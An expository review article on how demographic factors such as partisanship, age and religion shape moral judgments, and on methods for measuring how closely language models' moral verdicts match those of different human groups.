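# Demographic factors in moral judgment and their measurement in AI alignment studies

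## Moral judgment, demographic factors and alignment

People's moral judgments vary with their politics, age, gender, culture and religion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice to many people, and researchers have begun to ask whose judgments that advice reflects. This question is part of AI alignment, which studies whether AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Answering it requires methods from moral psychology, survey research and computer science.

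*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical dilemma from an online forum to illustrate how answers can differ. People on the forum describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In this case, the writer's brother has got into graduate school and wants help paying for it. The writer can afford to help but has two children, and refuses. One reply finds the writer in the right, because a parent owes more to children than to a brother. Another finds the writer in the wrong, because family comes first and the chance comes once in a lifetime. A third also finds the writer in the wrong, but because the writer ought to be a role model for the children.

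People can continue to disagree about the brother, but a single model has to respond to everyone who asks. In conversation, it can list considerations and decline to choose. Researchers usually rule out that response. Russo and colleagues, for example, required a one-word judgment, either "acceptable" or "unacceptable", followed by a rationale.

### Judgments, reasons and values

In these studies, a moral judgment is a verdict that an act is acceptable or wrong. Psychologists often use the term more broadly. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) defines moral judgments as evaluations of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture or subculture holds to be obligatory. This definition would cover "you are a selfish brother" as well as "you should have paid". *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes four classes: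 evaluations (that was bad), norm judgments (that is not permitted), wrongness judgments (that was morally wrong) and blame judgments (you deserve blame for it). A scale from "acceptable" to "wrong" combines two of these classes, since "acceptable" is a term used in norm judgments.

Haidt defines moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people in order to reach a moral judgment, but argues that it seldom produces the judgment. In Haidt's best-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Most people who hear the story immediately call it wrong and only then look for reasons. They suggest inbreeding or emotional harm, remember that the story rules out both, and often keep their verdict anyway. Haidt offered the theory that intuition comes first as a plausible alternative to older views, not as established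 fact, but it is reason enough not to treat the rationale under a forum verdict as a record of what produced the verdict.

Philosophers tend to mean something different by moral reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) treats it mainly as first-person thinking about what one ought to do. Its example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre in occupied Paris, torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. A forum commenter has the easier task of judging what someone else has already done, without facing any consequences.

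Values are broader than norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular acts. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as beliefs, tied to feeling, about desirable goals. They apply across situations, and each person ranks them by importance. Two people can therefore share a value and still disagree about the brother, as in the first, second and third replies, which all appeal to family. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use harm as an example. A utilitarian who cares about harm adds it up across everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use a person as a mere means, regardless of the total. We therefore cannot infer their verdicts from questionnaire results showing that both care about harm.

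### What a demographic factor is

A demographic factor is a recorded trait that places a person in a group, such as age, gender, religion or country. Partisanship, meaning attachment to a political party, counts as one here. It differs from ideology, which is a person's position on a left–right scale. A person can be well to the left and feel no attachment to any party.

A demographic factor in moral judgment has to be a trait of the person judging. Forum posts often give the ages and genders of the people in the story (one dilemma in Russo and colleagues' dataset concerns a 44-year-old woman and her 60-year-old fiancé), but those are facts about the situation. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) make the same distinction in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. The distinction matters because the situation can also affect judgments. In their survey of 132 people, respondents became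 about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the act that broke a moral rule when a stranger in the dilemma was replaced with someone close, such as a family member. A difference between two groups therefore means little if the groups read different dilemmas, as they may on a forum, where people choose which posts to answer.

Demographic factors predict judgments without necessarily causing them. Suppose that 70% of judges over 60 fault the writer for refusing to pay, against 50% of judges under 30. Knowing a judge's age then helps predict the verdict. But the older judges may also be more religious or more likely to be parents, and either could account for the difference. Haidt raises a similar doubt about beliefs. People who think that life begins at conception generally oppose abortion. Earlier researchers took the belief to explain the judgment, but Haidt argues that the judgment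 could just as plausibly produce the belief.

To find out whom a model agrees with, it is enough that demographic factors predict moral judgments. These predictions describe groups, though, and individual members can differ. In the invented example, three in ten of the older judges side with the writer. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially in how they rank values, while the average rankings of most societal groups are similar, so a group label is a poor basis for inferring one person's values.

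### Three senses of alignment

The term "alignment" is used in several senses. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), for example, distinguishes a system that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends. For moral judgment, the distinction among following instructions, acting well and agreeing with a population most often causes trouble.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives a definition on which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. A model that follows instructions can meet this definition without considering whether a request is morally acceptable. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that the training which teaches a model to write a helpful tutorial can equally teach it to write a phishing email. Following the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording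 helps with misunderstandings, but *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

A model acts well if it does or advises what is morally right and, on a stricter view, does so for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. To test either, researchers need a standard of rightness, and majority opinion is not obviously that standard, since the majority might be wrong about a given case.

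A model agrees with a population when it gives the same verdicts as a stated set of people. Kierans and colleagues express this as a prediction task: for a moral question q and a population π, estimate P(j | q, π), the probability of each possible judgment j among those people. They contrast this with applying a moral theory T, where the model must produce a judgment and a justification that validly derives it from T. Success at one task does not ensure success at the other, since a model could match public opinion on every dilemma without being able to construct a valid argument, or reason faultlessly from a theory that the public rejects.

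Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgments, shows the problem with treating a description of moral views as moral advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that critics objected to the narrow demographics behind its training data, especially because its developers presented it as a future source of moral judgment. A narrow sample is a more serious fault in a system meant to advise everyone than in one that describes what some people think. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a system can reflect majority values accurately and still impose serious burdens on minorities.

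Studies that compare a model's moral judgments with those of demographic groups measure how closely the model agrees with a population. Below, "alignment" refers to this agreement unless qualified, and a high score does not mean that the model behaves well.

### Agreement with people who disagree

Agreement between a model and people is harder to define when the people disagree with each other. Suppose 100 people judge the refusal to pay, and 60 call it acceptable. A researcher gives a model the same dilemma 100 times, and it answers "acceptable" 95 times. A benchmark that scored only the majority answer would give the model full marks, even though 40 people thought the writer was in the wrong and the model gave that verdict only five times.

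Distributional alignment is the closeness of the whole spread of a model's answers to the spread of human answers. With two possible verdicts one number captures the difference:

gap = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that are "acceptable" |

In the example, the gap is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35, or 35 percentage points. A gap of zero would be a perfect match. Russo and colleagues use this measure, prompting the model once for each human judgment they collected on a dilemma.

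The pooled gap is the difference between the model's figure and the rate for everyone surveyed, while a group gap uses the rate for one demographic group. Suppose the 100 people are 50 younger judges, 40 of whom accept the refusal, and 50 older judges, 20 of whom do. The model's 95% is 15 points above the younger group's 80% and 55 points above the older group's 40%. The pooled gap, measured from the overall rate of 60%, is 35 points, which doesn't describe either group.

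Real models have shown lopsidedness similar to that in this example. Russo and colleagues found that even the best-performing models often gave a single verdict on the dilemmas that divided people most. An earlier version of the paper (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) specifies that this verdict was usually "acceptable". The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites similar results for the Moral Machine, a worldwide experiment on dilemmas facing self-driving cars, in which larger models' choices matched people's overall preferences but were exaggerated and almost deterministic. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on deliberately ambiguous dilemmas and found that most newer releases favored the rule-abiding option more strongly than older ones did.

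Hedging does not solve the problem. If a model told all 100 people "it depends", its answer would not match the view of anyone who had reached a verdict. *Justice After Identity* also warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of people whose judgments rest on incompatible values.

### The claim about missing attributes

Researchers must know who belongs to which group to calculate a gap between groups, and often they don't. In the ethics section of their paper, Russo and colleagues write that moral reasoning depends on factors including culture, religion, partisanship, age and gender. Users may volunteer their partisanship, age and gender, but their cultural and religious background is not accessible, and inferring it would raise ethical concerns. Russo and colleagues concede that having this information might improve the analysis, but say that without it their approach gives "a conservative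 lower bound" on the alignment between models and people.

The claim that reported agreement is a lower bound means that true agreement between model and people is at least as good as the study reports. Information about judges' culture and religion could therefore reduce the measured gap between model and people but not increase it. Russo and colleagues assert this in one sentence and do not derive it. If the claim holds, missing data make a study too pessimistic about the model, which is the safer error. Otherwise, a study could report tolerable agreement even though the model's judgments differed greatly from those of people whose religion it did not record.

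The claim raises three questions: what people disclose about themselves and which people do so, what a researcher may infer about the rest given the error in the estimate and the rights of the person concerned, and whether the bound holds. The division between volunteered and inaccessible traits is also less clear than the ethics section suggests. Only some commenters had stated their age or gender, and Russo and colleagues estimated both, along with partisanship, from the forums where people had posted.

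### The steps of a study

Kierans and colleagues describe the basic procedure as relatively straightforward: researchers adapt an existing instrument, give it to people and to models, and compare the distributions. Demographic factors add work between adapting the instrument and comparing the distributions.

1. Choose a measure of moral judgment. Small changes of wording can move the result. In an experiment that Malle describes, 65% of participants said it was permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person and spared several. If "morally wrong" meant simply "not permissible", about 35% should have called the diversion wrong. Among other participants, who learned what the character had decided and then judged whether it was morally wrong, 49% did.

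2. Choose the demographic factors, with a reason to expect that each predicts judgments on the dilemmas in hand. This comes before data collection, because a trait that nobody recorded at the time may later be available only by inference.

3. Obtain the factors. A researcher can ask people directly, use what they have volunteered, or estimate what they have not said. The method affects who ends up in the sample as well as how accurate the labels are.

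4. Score the model. People and model should judge the same dilemmas in the same words, and the model should answer often enough to reveal a distribution. The pooled gap and the group gaps then come from the same set of answers.

5. Interpret the scores. A wide gap for older judges means that the model's answers lie far from theirs. Whether age is the reason is a separate question, and so is whether the model ought to move closer.

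## Choosing a measure of moral judgment

Researchers measure moral judgment mainly with value questionnaires, sacrificial dilemmas, conjoint experiments, and real dilemmas with community verdicts. Questionnaires mostly record the principles people endorse. The other three collect verdicts on particular acts, which a researcher needs to calculate a pooled gap or a group gap.

### Value questionnaires

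The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The theory began with five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. To count as a foundation, a concern has to come up often when people judge each other's conduct, trigger immediate feelings, appear in many cultures, show signs of being innate and fit an existing evolutionary explanation.

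The original MFQ has 30 items in two parts. In one part, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide what is right or wrong, such as "whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the other, they agree or disagree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the theory and the questionnaire. The new version, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, and respondents rate how well each describes them.

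The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is based on Schwartz's theory of values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important that everyone in the world be treated equally, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The European Social Survey includes a 21-item version. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used it with other survey questions to compare ten language models with about 50,000 people.

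Both questionnaires are short and cover many concerns, and the European survey also records its respondents' demographics. But neither measures how respondents judge a particular case. Some items also overlap closely with the demographic factors a study might examine. For example, the MFQ-2 purity item "I believe chastity is an important virtue" is also a teaching of several religions, so a gap between religious and secular respondents on it may reflect little more than their difference in religion.

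Critics of moral foundations theory dispute how many foundations there are. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) argue that moral judgment rests on perceived harm to a vulnerable victim, and that people disagree because they see harm in different places. On this view, someone who condemns the siblings in Haidt's story does perceive harm, even though the story stipulates that there is none. Defenders of the foundations, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, asked whether a theory that reduces all of morality to harm is too good to be true. Without settling this dispute, researchers can ask respondents how harmful an act is as well as whether it is wrong. If two groups' verdicts no longer differ after the analysis adjusts for perceived harm, their foundation scores explain little of the difference.

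Another objection is that the list of moral foundations isn't derived from any underlying principle. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* argues that the list therefore omits some moral domains, merges others and wrongly includes purity, which is not a problem of cooperation. Atari and colleagues have since accepted that fairness merged two concepts, and the MFQ-2 separates equality (equal treatment and outcomes) from proportionality (reward according to contribution). The correlation between the two averaged only 0.21 across 19 countries, so people who want equal incomes and people who want merit pay can get the same score on a single fairness scale.

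### Sacrificial dilemmas and process dissociation

In a sacrificial dilemma, respondents judge whether someone may harm one person to save several, as when a bystander diverts a runaway train. Gawronski and Conway call such a dilemma incongruent because the act is acceptable on utilitarian grounds, which concern outcomes, but not on deontological grounds, which forbid certain acts. Any answer that favors one principle also counts against the other. A respondent who accepts the killing might care a great deal about the lives saved, or might just have little aversion to killing.

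Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated these possibilities with a method known as process dissociation. It adds congruent dilemmas, in which the harm does not produce a better outcome, such as killing one person to spare others a minor injury. Both principles condemn that act. Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and D the probability that aversion to causing harm decides it when concern for outcomes does not. Then:

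share rejecting harm in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

share rejecting harm in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose two groups each reject harm in 40% of incongruent dilemmas, so they get the same usual score. The first group rejects harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and the second in 60%. For the first group, U = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and D = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. For the second, U = 0.20 and D = 0.50. The first group cares more about outcomes and is more averse to causing harm, and these differences cancel out in the incongruent dilemmas.

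Conway and Gawronski's experiments support treating U and D as distinct. Extra mental load lowered U without changing D, and a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D without changing U.

The method still cannot distinguish aversion to harm from a general reluctance to act. A later alternative, the CNI model, estimates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction. In a discussion on Minds Online, a philosophy website, one of the researchers using the model reported that psychopaths were less sensitive to consequences than other people, so calling their judgments utilitarian is misleading. The same researcher conceded that the usual set of dilemmas is too small to fit the model to individuals. Researchers can therefore use it to compare groups, but not to score each respondent and relate those scores to age or religion.

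Sacrificial dilemmas are useful for studying how people trade harm against outcomes. Because they involve life-or-death choices, they are a poor guide to the advice people seek about relatives, money and promises.

### Conjoint experiments

In a forced-choice conjoint experiment, researchers build cases from randomly combined features and ask respondents to choose between two cases or between two responses to one case. The Moral Machine used this design. A sample item based on the tuition dilemma might read: "A man refuses to pay for his brother's degree. He had promised to help. He has two children. Is the refusal acceptable or wrong?" Other respondents would see versions that omit the promise, the children, or both.

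The usual summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the change in the probability of a response when one feature changes, averaged over the other features in the proportions in which respondents saw them. Suppose that these shares of respondents call the refusal wrong:

| | No promise | Promise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No children | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Two children | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

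If half of the cases mention children, the AMCE of the promise is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 points. If 80% of them do, it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points, although nobody's judgments have changed. Two studies of the same population can therefore report different effects if they show different mixtures of cases.

Random assignment means that the promise itself caused the difference, which comparing naturally occurring cases cannot establish. But an AMCE measures only the change in a group's share. A promise that moves one group from 10% to 30% and another from 70% to 90% has the same effect in both, even though the groups disagree about almost every case. An alignment study should therefore also report the underlying shares.

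A study that measured only shares would also miss how judgments shift with context. Sauter and Schirmer calculated an AMCE for each change of context. They found that the model OpenHermes 2.5 fell into the same broad category as the human respondents on only 35% of 20 dilemmas, against 65% for GPT-4o mini. But when emotional detail was added to the dilemmas, OpenHermes's shifts followed the human shifts more closely than GPT-4o mini's did, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.50. With 20 dilemmas, the difference in correlation could be due to chance, but it illustrates why a study might measure both shares and shifts.

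### Real dilemmas with community verdicts

Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole is a forum for everyday conflicts like the one over the brother's tuition. Commenters can fault the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or they can ask for more information. A researcher can reduce these responses to two verdicts by counting "the writer" and "everyone" as "unacceptable", counting "the other party" and "no one" as "acceptable", and setting aside requests for information. The forum labels each post with the verdict of its top-voted comment. This label doesn't show how much commenters disagreed, so a study of distributional alignment has to count the verdicts in individual comments.

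Like the problems people bring to chatbots, these posts are detailed and have ordinary stakes. They also give only one side of the story. Commenters choose which cases to judge and can read earlier replies first, and most do not state their demographics. A researcher can avoid much of this by showing the posts to a recruited panel, asking for verdicts in private and recording demographics. A panel costs more than downloading existing comments, and its members are less interested in the cases than forum regulars are.

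### Measurement invariance

If two groups value loyalty equally, but members of one tend to give high ratings to any statement about their country, that group will score higher on a loyalty scale. A questionnaire with measurement invariance avoids this problem because it measures the same thing on the same scale in both groups.

Researchers test for invariance with a factor model, which treats each answer as the product of an unobserved trait:

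answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is how strongly an item tracks the trait, and the intercept is the answer expected when the trait is at zero. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, describe the levels of invariance that researchers usually test in turn:

- **Configural:** the same items group together into the same traits. Without this, there is no common trait to compare.
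- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how the trait relates to other variables, such as age.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are also equal. Only then can researchers compare averages.

At each level, the researcher sets the relevant numbers equal across groups and checks whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. If two groups both average 3 on loyalty and the loading is 1, intercepts of 0 and 0.5 produce average answers of 3.0 and 3.5, a gap that comes entirely from how the groups use the scale.

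The original MFQ has a poor record on measurement invariance. Atari and colleagues recount that the 20-item version failed a test across 27 countries, and that a comparison of Iran with the United States failed at all three levels. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found five foundations across 30 societies. But the loadings differed between Western and non-Western societies, so even this more favorable result does not justify comparing averages. The problem also affects comparisons between men and women. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation to 1,496 students and could not establish metric invariance between the sexes.

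The MFQ-2 does better. Atari and colleagues tested it in 19 countries with a method that tolerates small differences between countries and counts the loadings and intercepts that clearly vary. By convention, no more than 25% may vary. For care, 5.3% of intercepts varied. Loyalty only just passed, at 24.6%, and purity failed, at 39.5%. Researchers can therefore compare national averages on every foundation except purity. To compare age groups or religions, they would have to run the test again for those groups.

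The World Values Survey has asked people about their values and beliefs since 1981. Wightman and colleagues cite a study that found its value scales lacked configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They also cite evidence of metric invariance for the PVQ in the European survey. Sheppard and colleagues, who reviewed 233 publications, report that the 21-item PVQ has partial scalar invariance, which means that only some intercepts match across cultures. No instrument in their review had full scalar invariance.

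A researcher cannot fit a factor model to single verdicts because the model needs a set of items, but groups can still understand a question differently. One group may take "wrong" to mean forbidden and another to mean unkind. To check for this before the main study, a researcher can ask a few people from each group to explain the case and the answer options in their own words.

### Getting answers from a model

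Language models add further problems, the first being that they may not give a usable answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) tested ten then-current models on the 62 statements of an online political quiz, which offers degrees of agreement and disagreement but no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, the most compliant model gave a usable answer to 76% of the statements, and four models gave none. In a sample of the unusable answers, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were outright refusals.

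Forcing a choice produced more answers, but many of them changed in another format. When Röttger and colleagues instead asked for free text that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in multiple choice, and a Mistral model did the same with 23. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements when the researchers made small wording changes, such as replacing "your view" with "your thoughts".

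These models are old, and newer ones answer more readily, though to varying degrees. Wightman and colleagues asked ten recent models for a number on a scale and found refusal rates from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare the models on equal terms, they dropped eight questions that at least one model had never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the remaining scores don't measure agreement on those topics.

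Researchers should report refusals and show how much they could change the result. Suppose a model is given a dilemma 100 times, refuses 20 times, and says "acceptable" 60 times. The share of "acceptable" is 75% of the answers given. It would be 60% if all the missing answers had been "wrong", and 80% if all had been "acceptable". Answers of "it depends" need a separate category, and the people in the study should have the same option.

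A study should also ask people and models the same question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models answered questions about a witness to a crime, sometimes one committed by a friend or relative. The models' median rate of "yes" answers was above 90% for "Is it right to report it?" and much lower for "Do people report it?" Their answers to "Do you report it?" were close to their answers about what is right. If a study asks people for their own verdict but asks a model to predict what people do, the difference in wording will create a gap between their answers.

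Another choice is how the model produces its text. A model generates each word from a set of probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest word, so it yields one fixed answer, while sampling draws at random and reveals a spread. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small open models with respondents to the World Values Survey. For one Mistral model, the mean squared difference from American respondents (zero would be a perfect match) depended heavily on the method:

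| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning, then number | 0.188 | 0.022 |

The equivalent difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. So the same model looks either fairly close to Americans or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians, depending on the settings.

Libovický recommends having the model reason before it answers, drawing at least 100 samples and using several metrics. The advice on sampling is sound for any study of distributions, because the 95% margin of error on a share near one half falls from about 31 percentage points with 10 samples to about 10 with 100. The case for reasoning first is weaker. Reasoning combined with sampling improved the match for three of the models but raised the difference for EuroLLM from 0.059 to 0.125, and Sauter and Schirmer found that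 reasoning made little difference in their dilemmas. Researchers should therefore test models with and without it.

Repeating one prompt shows only how random the model's answers are. Sauter and Schirmer presented each dilemma in three wordings and two answer orders, ten times per combination, so that the 60 answers would also average out the effects of wording and order.

A model can closely match people's answers to each question and still differ in how those answers are related. People who give one answer tend to give certain others, and Libovický measured how far the models reproduced these correlations. On this measure, human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95, and models differed from people by about 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral setup with the best match on individual questions had far more rigid patterns than any human population. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral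 judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar mismatch in judgments of a doctor who reports fraudulent billing. Models and people both rated the doctor's character higher for reporting, but all five models also attributed to the doctor a stronger wish to help others, and people did not.

Finally, the test may have been in the model's training data. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly because the World Values Survey's questions and published results are probably in that data. Using the European survey reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because that survey dates from 2002. Old Reddit threads carry the same risk, since the verdicts appear below the posts. Posts written after the model's training data ends are safer. A researcher who has only older posts can alter their details and check whether the model's answers change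 when a human panel's do not.

### Matching the instrument to the question

The best default for studying whose verdicts a model reproduces is to recruit a panel and have its members judge realistic dilemmas by choosing between "acceptable" and "wrong". The dilemmas can come from forum posts, but the forum's own verdicts are a weaker source of human judgments than the panel's because little is known about who gave them.

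A conjoint experiment is better when the question is why groups diverge, for example whether older respondents give more weight to a promise. It needs enough respondents in each group to estimate every effect separately. Sacrificial dilemmas are worth using only in studies of the trade-off between harm and outcomes, and only with congruent cases included. For comparing broad values across countries, the 21-item PVQ has the strongest evidence of invariance among the questionnaires covered here. The MFQ-2 is the choice for studies of moral foundations that do not compare purity across countries. Either questionnaire can also accompany a set of dilemmas to test whether values explain differences in verdicts.

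The choice of cases affects the result whichever instrument a researcher uses. If nearly everyone condemns an act, a model that condemns it will be close to every group's judgment, and enough such cases will make the model look well aligned. A pilot with human judges can show which dilemmas divide people. The researcher should then fix the mix of easy and divisive cases before seeing the model's answers, and report the gap between model and human judgments separately for each kind.

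## What partisanship predicts and how to record it

Most research on politics and morality uses the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so researchers know more about the principles that liberals and conservatives endorse than about their verdicts on particular acts. Studies also usually record ideology by asking people to place themselves on a scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". The findings apply to supporters of a party only to the extent that party and ideology are correlated.

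### Differences in moral principles

The classic paper, *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), reports four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally.

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples to test this finding. The basic pattern held, but its size depended heavily on who took part. Of roughly 227,000 participants, 192,870 came from YourMorals.org, a website where visitors choose to fill in questionnaires about morality. *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* (Young, 2021) reports that the political differences in this group were about double those in independent samples. People who seek out such a site probably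 have more interest in politics and more extreme views than average.

Most of the samples from identified countries were American. In *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, Castilla-Estévez (2026) therefore pooled results for 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and found correlations close to those of Kivikangas and colleagues. The table compares them with correlations from Haidt's *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably* (2016) for 28,596 people, mostly from the United States. A positive correlation means people further to the right endorse the foundation more.

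| Foundation | Castilla-Estévez: correlation | Overlap | Haidt: correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 88% | −0.29 | 76% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 80% | −0.43 | 64% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 77% | 0.43 | 64% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 67% | 0.55 | 52% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 70% | 0.54 | 53% |

The overlap columns translate each correlation into a comparison between two groups: people one standard deviation to the left of the average and people one standard deviation to the right. If scores follow a bell curve and rise steadily with ideology, a correlation of r puts the two group averages 2r standard deviations apart, and the spread within each group is √(1 − r²). Then:

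d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

Here d is the distance between the averages divided by the spread within the groups, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For authority outside the United States, d = 0.777 / 0.922 = 0.84, so the two curves share 67% of their area. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person on the political right would have the higher authority score about 72% of the time. The difference is real, but it would be a poor basis for guessing an individual's views.

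The correlations also vary between populations. In Castilla-Estévez's account, Kivikangas and colleagues found larger political differences in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they compared. Castilla-Estévez found that fairness and authority divided left from right more sharply in countries with more individualistic or egalitarian values. *Liberals vs Conservatives*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Kivikangas and colleagues as reporting correlations close to zero among Black respondents in representative samples. The notes also cite Davis and colleagues, who also found weak correlations in two samples and suspected that some MFQ items measure religiosity or racial identity along with moral concerns. Young reports that conservative women valued care about as much as liberal women did, so conservative men accounted for the political difference on that foundation.

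In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas writes that people less invested in politics are more alike across the political divide. People who mention their party unprompted are probably more invested in politics than those who don't, so a study that relies on volunteered labels could overstate the gap between all supporters of the two parties.

### Which comes first, morals or politics?

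According to moral foundations theory, intuitions about right and wrong lead people toward a political side. People may instead pick a side first, perhaps from family or friends, and then endorse its principles. A single survey can't distinguish these accounts. A panel study, in which the same people are surveyed more than once, can at least show whether moral views predict later politics better than politics predicts later moral views.

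In a panel of Australian twins, Smith and colleagues found that people's moral foundations changed considerably over time and that these changes did little to explain changes in their politics. Haidt, who had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for a journal, objected that the first wave measured each foundation with only two questions but ideology with 23. In Haidt's own data, cutting the questions per foundation from six to two lowered their average reliability (how consistently they measure the same thing, on a scale where 1 is perfect) from 0.74 to 0.53. Scores from a noisy measure can change even when the trait has not, and they predict other things poorly.

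Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) responded to such criticism in *Ideology Justifies Morality* with three panels: more than a thousand members of the American National Election Studies panel, over 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online. According to Penn State, Hatemi's university, morals did not predict ideology, while ideology was two or three times better at predicting morals. The researchers themselves are more cautious, reporting consistent evidence that political attitudes are stable but only "some evidence" that these attitudes predict moral foundations better than moral foundations predict them. They also found no sign that poor measurement explained the earlier results.

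Haidt also raises an objection that applies even to well-measured panels: ideology is a public identity, which people may keep after their moral outlook has shifted a little. We have no reason to expect someone who becomes more compassionate after traveling in a poor country to change parties within two years. So a panel of adults could miss the influence that moral intuitions had when the participants first formed their politics. The panel evidence makes it plausible that politics shapes adults' answers to a moral questionnaire, but it does not rule out influence in the other direction. It also does not show whether politics changes their verdicts on a case like the brother's tuition.

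An alignment study can measure a partisan gap without settling this dispute, but the dispute affects how to analyze it. Suppose Republicans and Democrats differ by 12 points on a set of dilemmas, but by only 4 after adjusting for MFQ scores. If moral intuitions produced the party loyalties, the adjustment removes a common cause, and party itself explains little. If party loyalty produced the MFQ scores, the adjustment removes part of the effect of party. A researcher should report both figures and treat the unadjusted one as the group difference.

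### Harm to whom?

Schein and Gray's view that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm implies that liberals and conservatives share one morality but apply it differently. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* that develops this idea. The study attributes political disagreement to different "assumptions of vulnerability", meaning beliefs about who or what is easily harmed. The researchers asked about these beliefs in relation to the environment, marginalized people, the powerful and the divine. They found that the assumptions predicted behavior and that changing them experimentally changed moral judgments.

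The tuition dilemma shows how this could work without any politics. Two judges may care equally about harm but reach opposite verdicts because one thinks of the writer's children as vulnerable and the other thinks of the brother, who could lose a rare chance.

Defenders of separate foundations reply that this account stretches the idea of harm. *Liberals vs Conservatives* notes that Schein and Gray treat loyalty and purity as values whose violation leads people to perceive concrete harm. If every disapproved act seems harmful to someone, the theory becomes hard to refute. In a blog post, *The politics of disgust animated for the age of Trump* (2016), Haidt reports that scores on the purity foundation, which he calls sanctity there, predict attitudes on many political issues even among people at the same point on the left–right scale. Purity scores therefore add information beyond ideology,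 although perceived harm could still explain them.

The experimental result is the strongest evidence for the harm-based account of moral judgment because it shows that beliefs about vulnerability can change a judgment, though it doesn't show that they explain all political disagreement. Researchers studying dilemmas can ask respondents whom an act harms as well as how harmful it is. If partisans name different victims, they disagree at least partly about the facts of the case.

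### Political issues and everyday dilemmas

People who disagree about moral principles may still agree about particular cases. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2025) tested this with 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States. Respondents saw pairs of short descriptions, drawn from a set of 74, and chose which act was more wrong. In one pair, one man lied about how many days he had taken off work and another left his dog out in the rain as punishment.

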